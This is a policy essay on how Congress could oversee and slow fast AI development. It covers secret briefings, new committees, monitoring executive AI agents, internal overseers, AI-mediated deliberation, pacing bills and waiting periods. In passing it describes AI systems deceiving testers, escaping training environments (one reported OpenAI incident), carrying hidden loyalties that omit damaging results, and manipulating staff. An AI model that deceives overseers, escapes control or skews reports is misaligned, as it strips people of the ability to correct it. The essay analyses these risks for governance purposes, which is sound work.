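Congress created the arrangement in 1980, after a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. President Carter hadn't told the intelligence committees beforehand. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested telling a smaller group in future so that "at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* explains that the 1980 law explicitly denied Congress the power to approve or reject a particular operation.

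The eight have some leverage. A president might hesitate if all of them objected. They could also persuade the intelligence committees not to refill the fund that pays for new covert actions, but Congress refills it only once a year, and the eight would first have to tell the committees why. In the training-run case, the system would have escaped long before the next budget.

Representative Jane Harman complained in 2006 that members "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel" or discuss a briefing with committee colleagues. A legislator who first learns in such a briefing that an AI system may be deceiving its testers could hardly question the evidence. But the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* reports that the ban on telling colleagues seems to be a convention, not a binding rule. The law's sponsors had expected the eight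 members briefed to decide when to inform the full committees, and the committees to write procedures for this. As of 2013, the committees' rules didn't appear to contain any such procedures.

Congress could therefore make some improvements to the briefings by changing its own rules, which does not require the president's signature. For AI briefings, each of the eight members could bring a cleared technical adviser, and any two members from different parties could call in the full committees. The executive branch might respond by briefing the eight less. When the House intelligence committee tried in 2009 to take control of the limits on such briefings, the administration said the president's advisers would recommend a veto.

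### A committee, a research office and a power to cut off computing

The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a special committee of both chambers to address the danger of automated AI research, a threat it calls significant and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. A joint committee could hold one set of hearings instead of two. The gradual handover of research to AI is a good subject for it. But most joint committees can't send bills to either chamber. Without that power, this one could inform Congress quickly but would have to wait for other committees to act.

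Even a strong mandate doesn't guarantee agreement. In 2011 Congress gave twelve members from both chambers about three and a half months to agree on a plan to cut the deficit. It promised them a vote on their bill without amendments or a filibuster, and scheduled automatic spending cuts in case they failed. They still couldn't agree on a plan. A committee on AI might likewise understand a system perfectly and still disagree about whether to stop it.

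O'Keefe concentrates on expertise. He proposes a technical office for Congress, the Congressional AI Research Office, in which the majority party would get more money for staff but the minority's share would be protected. He doesn't want Congress to depend on executive bodies such as CAISI for its information, but he expects the office to rely heavily on tests by the executive and outside groups, and wants its staff to be able to find the flaws in those tests. He admits that the office alone is unlikely to wake Congress from its "current slumber".

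*Rapid fire governance*, a blog post that presents some of its own ideas as bad ones, proposes that Congress have AI as capable as the executive branch's and as much total computing power. Congress's AI agents would monitor every input, output and chain of reasoning of the executive's agents. If they found unconstitutional behavior, Congress could quickly suspend payments for the executive's computing. The post argues that at AI speed, a month's delay could allow the equivalent of years of damage to democracy.

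This would shorten the time it takes to notice a problem and fix it. But under *Chadha*, Congress couldn't cancel money it had already granted without passing a new law, which the president could veto. It could instead fund the project's computing two weeks at a time, so the money would run out unless Congress renewed it. A deadlock would then stop the project, along with any work on defenses against a rival's attack, unless Congress funded that work separately. Complete access would also give spies a second place to steal from, and presidents would probably resist it as an intrusion on confidential advice.

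### Overseers inside a government project

If the government ran the leading AI project, overseers inside it could learn of a problem before Congress did. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists about how to organize such a project. Harris and Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, argue that the project needs checks from the beginning, because a small group that already controls such powerful AI could corrupt any later attempt to restrain it.

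Harris and Harris borrow an idea from nuclear command. Their sources say base commanders can launch nuclear weapons in some circumstances, subject to additional checks, because there may be no time to ask the president. Harris and Harris would similarly let a few people make narrowly defined decisions immediately and send larger ones to someone more accountable to voters. Those few people might be allowed to cut off an intruder, for example, but not to decide whether to keep training a suspect system.

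Their most practical recommendation is that overseers talk directly and constantly to the project's technical researchers. They report that some AI companies use their policy staff as a "smokescreen" to filter what the government hears, and that dozens of people in government and the companies complained to them privately about this. A legislator who spoke only to the project's director would also get filtered information.

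Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical staff report at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. Each reporting threshold would be well below the level that requires a pause, so overseers would have some warning. Technical staff could also trigger an emergency pause themselves. Concerns they raised through a separate dissent channel would have to be resolved, not just recorded, and a representative could speak for a researcher who wanted to stay anonymous.

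Urgent warnings could travel through a system like CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send critical intelligence to top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar channel for AI could remove most of the 30 days people took to notice the decision in the timing test.

But under this design the warnings would go to the project's leaders, auditors and risk monitors, none of whom are legislators. The experts on the project's board are not legislators either. Harris and Harris want the project to answer to elected representatives but do not say how. Congress could add the members of one committee to the list of recipients. This would take little effort, and the members would hear of a danger on the same day as the officials who might prefer to keep it quiet.

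### Experiments with AI-assisted deliberation

Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities ran the best-known experiments on AI as a mediator, published in *Science* in 2024. They tested a system called the Habermas Machine. People in small groups each wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several statements the group might agree on, predicted how each member would rank them, and returned the one likely to win the most support. Members criticized that statement, and the system revised it.

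The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. A virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population, produced similar results. However, the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, and the system didn't check facts. Today's models would probably write better statements, but everyone in a group can still accept a statement that is wrong.

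AI companies have also consulted the public. Ovadya and colleagues describe how Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI model. The company trained a research model on the results and later used one of the principles in training a model it released. The experiment showed that public views can shape a model's training, but they had little effect on the released model.

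Local and state governments have tried similar tools on a larger scale. For about a month in early 2025, officials around Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked residents for ideas about the area's future. Nearly 8,000 people took part and cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas, which Google's AI tools helped sort. California started a state program, Engaged California, in February 2025 and first used it to ask survivors of the Los Angeles fires about recovery. These programs show that thousands of people can contribute within weeks. But the participants volunteered, so they may not have represented their neighbors, and officials could ignore the results.

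*Rapid fire governance* describes a future in which AI runs millions of citizens' assemblies in parallel and participants have free time because AI has taken their jobs. Cheaper assemblies would be useful well before then. But none of these trials tested a secret, high-stakes choice under a deadline. Participants discussed public questions and could look things up or talk to their families, and a slow decision would not have led to disaster. An experiment could come closer by giving several groups of legislators the same classified exercise and two days to decide, with an AI mediator for only half the groups.

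### Who controls the legislature's AI?

If Congress used AI to oversee an AI project, it might depend on a model made by that project or by a company the project pays. A model with a hidden loyalty could leave the most damaging test result out of its summary. *Rapid fire governance* suggests auditing how developers train their models and having several independent AI systems check one another. It recommends setting up the first trustworthy systems while people still do much of the work of building AI, since later auditors would otherwise have to rely on AI they had no reason to trust. Until such audits exist, Congress could at least give the same evidence to models from rival companies and have its staff investigate where the answers differ. This would catch one biased model more easily than a mistake that all the models share.

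Even without a hidden loyalty, a model that is good at writing statements people will accept could also manipulate them toward a conclusion its operator wants. Harris and Harris worry that AI could persuade a project's own staff to do things they normally wouldn't. They would bar anyone from using a highly persuasive system alone, and legislators need the same protection.

A member who reads a one-page summary before voting may know what the testers concluded but be unable to tell whether they were right. Staff from each party could ask AI for the best case against their own side's position, then question the testers about it in front of the members. That would take a day or two longer than reading a summary, but members would hear the evidence challenged before they voted.

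Secrecy is the hardest obstacle, because deliberating faster doesn't give more people access to secret information. The members of the atomic energy committee were well informed for three decades, while the public often couldn't judge the committee's work. A citizens' assembly that could decide in an afternoon wouldn't help if nobody could tell it about the training run.

An assembly could still decide in public, years earlier, how much worse it would be to lose control of AI than to fall behind a rival. Ovadya and colleagues describe a level of public power at which a decision takes effect unless the authority changes or vetoes it through a procedure fixed in advance. If Congress adopted the assembly's answer on those terms and required any veto to be public, an official who kept the training run secret still couldn't secretly change how much risk the country had agreed to take.

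## Can a government slow AI development to make time for debate?

Even a legislature that learns, meets and votes as quickly as it can may need more time than a fast takeoff allows. In the earlier example, Congress needed 29 days to debate and stop a training run, but the system escaped after 20. A government could also slow AI development so that large decisions come up less often. If decisions came every six weeks instead of every three, Congress could pass a law as fast as it passed the 2008 bank rescue and still have four weeks to see how it worked before the next decision.

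The pace of a takeoff depends partly on how much computing power companies use for training and whether they let a new model work on its successor, and governments can restrict both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly, and that this would give the public more time to deliberate. He mainly wants the delay because he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would let researchers greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

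Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. Congress could also waste extra time, which helps legislators only if somebody tells them what the models can do and something forces them to decide. None of the major federal bills became law in the roughly eight months between the Mythos announcement and early December 2026.

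### Spending a lead

How long a government can pause for debate depends on its lead over its rivals. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October, found a larger gap in cybersecurity. The table shows how much of each lead would remain if American developers stopped completely while Congress worked and Chinese developers kept their current pace.

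| Time Congress takes | Three-month lead | Six-and-a-half-month lead in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days, like the 2008 bank rescue | 2.6 months left | 6.1 months left |
| 45 days, like the PATRIOT Act | 1.5 months left | 5 months left |
| 6 months, a fast ordinary statute | 3 months behind | Half a month left |
| 12 months, like California's SB 53 | 9 months behind | 5.5 months behind |

A three-month lead would therefore be long enough for an emergency law but not for an ordinary one.

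Slowing down would make the lead last longer than stopping would. If the leader works at a fraction *s* of its rival's pace, a lead of *G* months lasts *G*/(1 − *s*) months. At half speed, the three-month lead would last six months, about as long as a fast statute takes, and officials would face about four large decisions in those six months instead of nine. The leader gives up three months of progress either way, so the better option depends on what Congress has to decide. A full stop suits an emergency that one short law can settle, but Congress would do better with the slower pace if the subject needs hearings and a lot of bargaining.

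The true lead is uncertain because both estimates compare public models, and developers in either country may have stronger ones they haven't released. If the best unreleased American model is four months ahead of the best public American one, and the best unreleased Chinese model is two months ahead of the best public Chinese one, the real lead would be five months. If those two figures were reversed, it would be one month. American officials can ask their own companies what they have built, but they have to rely on intelligence to learn what Chinese companies have built. Neither estimate directly measures the lead in AI's ability to do AI research, which would matter most in an intelligence explosion. A thief who copied the leading model's weights could also end the lead immediately.

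A national law could at least slow all the American companies together. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors at home and abroad. In September, OpenAI temporarily halted the training and testing of its strongest models after one of its AI agents got out of a training environment. OpenAI says the halt came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Companies could agree among themselves to slow down, but Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without the government's support.

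### Who would set the limit?

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to preserve individual freedom and human control.

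The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but the companies would make that decision unless a legislature or regulator got involved.

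Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a way of expressing pretraining loss that Pachocki had proposed earlier in November. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. He also gave three drawbacks of using perplexity as a limit: it misses much of what makes a model capable, companies can easily game it, and it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. For example, a company could stop pretraining just short of the limit and then spend ten times as much on teaching the model to write code. The model might become much better at AI research while its score stayed the same.

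Legislators would also struggle to judge a limit expressed in perplexity, and few voters could say what score is too low. They could more easily debate whether a new model should have to wait two months before it starts building the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a speed limit as one of five principles for a federal law. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Such a law would divide the gradual handover of research to AI into a series of dated decisions, which legislators could follow more easily.

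*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI. The bill would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, limit how fast companies' models grow in capability or what resources companies use to develop them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. Congress would vote on these powers but not on the limits themselves, which CAISI would oversee. CAISI is part of a department whose secretary answers to the president.

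Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't start for 18 months. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin around December 2028. By then, at the pace METR measured, the best models' time horizon would have grown 32-fold. The commerce secretary's power to order emergency halts would begin almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes this power as "targeted" at models that pose a serious and immediate danger. For the first 18 months, the act would mainly give the secretary more power, before most of the standards that might guide its use existed. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments in November, which means they could add a simple limit to the text, such as a 60-day wait, to apply until CAISI writes its own.

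Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. It would permanently outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years.

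Under the bill, Congress itself would decide the largest question, whether anyone may build such AI at all. The pause would also continue unless the department acted. However, the department would control when the pause ended, and a president who wanted to resume quickly could have it write weak rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. The incoming Democratic majorities would still need his signature or enough votes to override a veto.

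| Proposal | Who would set the limit | What Congress would vote on |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman's evolving limits | AI companies, by agreement | Nothing, as proposed |
| Amodei's waiting period | Congress at first, then an agency that could lengthen it | The initial length |
| SAFE AI Act | CAISI | CAISI's powers, but not the limits |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress for the ban, and a new department for the rules that end the pause | The ban and the pause |

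### How much time would a waiting period buy?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposals, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland generously assumed that the waiting period began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model. Under these assumptions, it would delay the first superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

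Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping it throughout a takeoff would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days. These estimates are medians of wide ranges, and the group's simulations had recently assigned a low probability to the speedup that METR found at Anthropic.

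The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he raised the slower speed from 50 to 85. Even if six more generations of models remained before a critical one, six 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

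A waiting period might help legislators more than these totals suggest, because it starts again with each new model. In the earlier timing test, they needed 80 days to notice a decision, debate it and enforce a remedy. A 90-day wait would leave them 10 days to spare before the model could begin improving its successor. A 60-day wait would be 20 days too short, unless the company told Congress on the first day, which would cut the time needed to 50 days. But the company would already have trained the model, which could still escape during the wait.

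### Rivals, verification and cost

The most common objection to slowing down is that China might not do the same. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build the most advanced AI first. But he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to slow down somewhat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the country has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back. Export controls on chips, for example, could lengthen the lead by slowing a rival, which would leave more time for debate.

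Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and that the American lead is nowhere near that long. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but Lifland reads him as believing that a domestic slowdown could be enough. The president's negotiators would have much of the control over the terms of a joint slowdown, although a formal treaty would also need the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

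Each country would have to check that the other was keeping its promise, which is hard even inside a cooperative company. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of the company had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain about it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish figures on how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations monitor these figures from within the company. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. These measures would not show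 whether a Chinese laboratory was keeping to an agreed limit. Computing power is probably easier to check from outside than a model's abilities because it requires chips, buildings and electricity. Lifland prefers caps on the computing power used for AI research over limits based on a model's abilities.

Delay can also harm people who are ill. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, slowing AI would lead to preventable deaths unless the slowdown spared medical research. Engineers can estimate how long a cure might take, but the public should decide whether to delay it to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and patients have as much right to take part in that decision as people who fear AI.

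Altman and Amodei run two of the leading companies, so critics can also object that common limits could make it harder for others to overtake them. Limits may still be a good idea, but that conflict of interest is a strong reason for someone else to set them.

### When a few officials order the slowdown

The few officials who might race ahead without consulting anyone could also slow AI that way. The NSA privately asked companies to pause their cryptography research, and OpenAI's leaders decided on their own pause. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt. A poll by Transformer found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown, but this doesn't show how much of the country's lead in AI they would give up for one.

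Lifland thinks arguments over whether to block a model are unavoidable because the science of assessing risk is still so immature. He would still give the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own products. Amodei also thinks the government should have this power, but he wants a well-defined process that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls."

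### Decisions that expire

A provisional decision settles only what can't wait and sets a date by which someone else must make the lasting choice. For example, a law might let an official halt a suspect training run for 30 days but require the official to give a congressional committee the evidence within two days. Congress would decide whether the country should build the system. Until it voted, nobody could delete the model's weights, publish them or use the system for research.

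A provisional decision works only if Congress still has a real choice when it expires. If a rival is 60 days behind, a 30-day halt would use up half the lead but still let Congress choose to race, while a 90-day halt would let the rival overtake before Congress voted. Letting development continue for 30 days wouldn't be provisional if the system could escape after 20, since Congress might have nothing left to vote on. An official who wasn't confident about when the rival would catch up or when the system could escape would usually do best to order a short halt and give Congress the evidence immediately.

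Other decisions can't be provisional because they take effect all at once. A president can't withdraw a model's weights a month after publishing them, or undo a missile strike. It is harder to tell when a temporary permission is becoming permanent. If Congress let a project hand its research to AI for six months, for example, the human researchers might be unable to take it back afterwards. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could reduce this danger by using its power over human oversight to make companies keep a team that could resume the work.

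Limits that loosen over time, as Altman and Brockman propose, would also be hard to tighten again once companies had built models beyond the old limit. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligent AI, but this would work only if people still controlled the system enough to destroy it.
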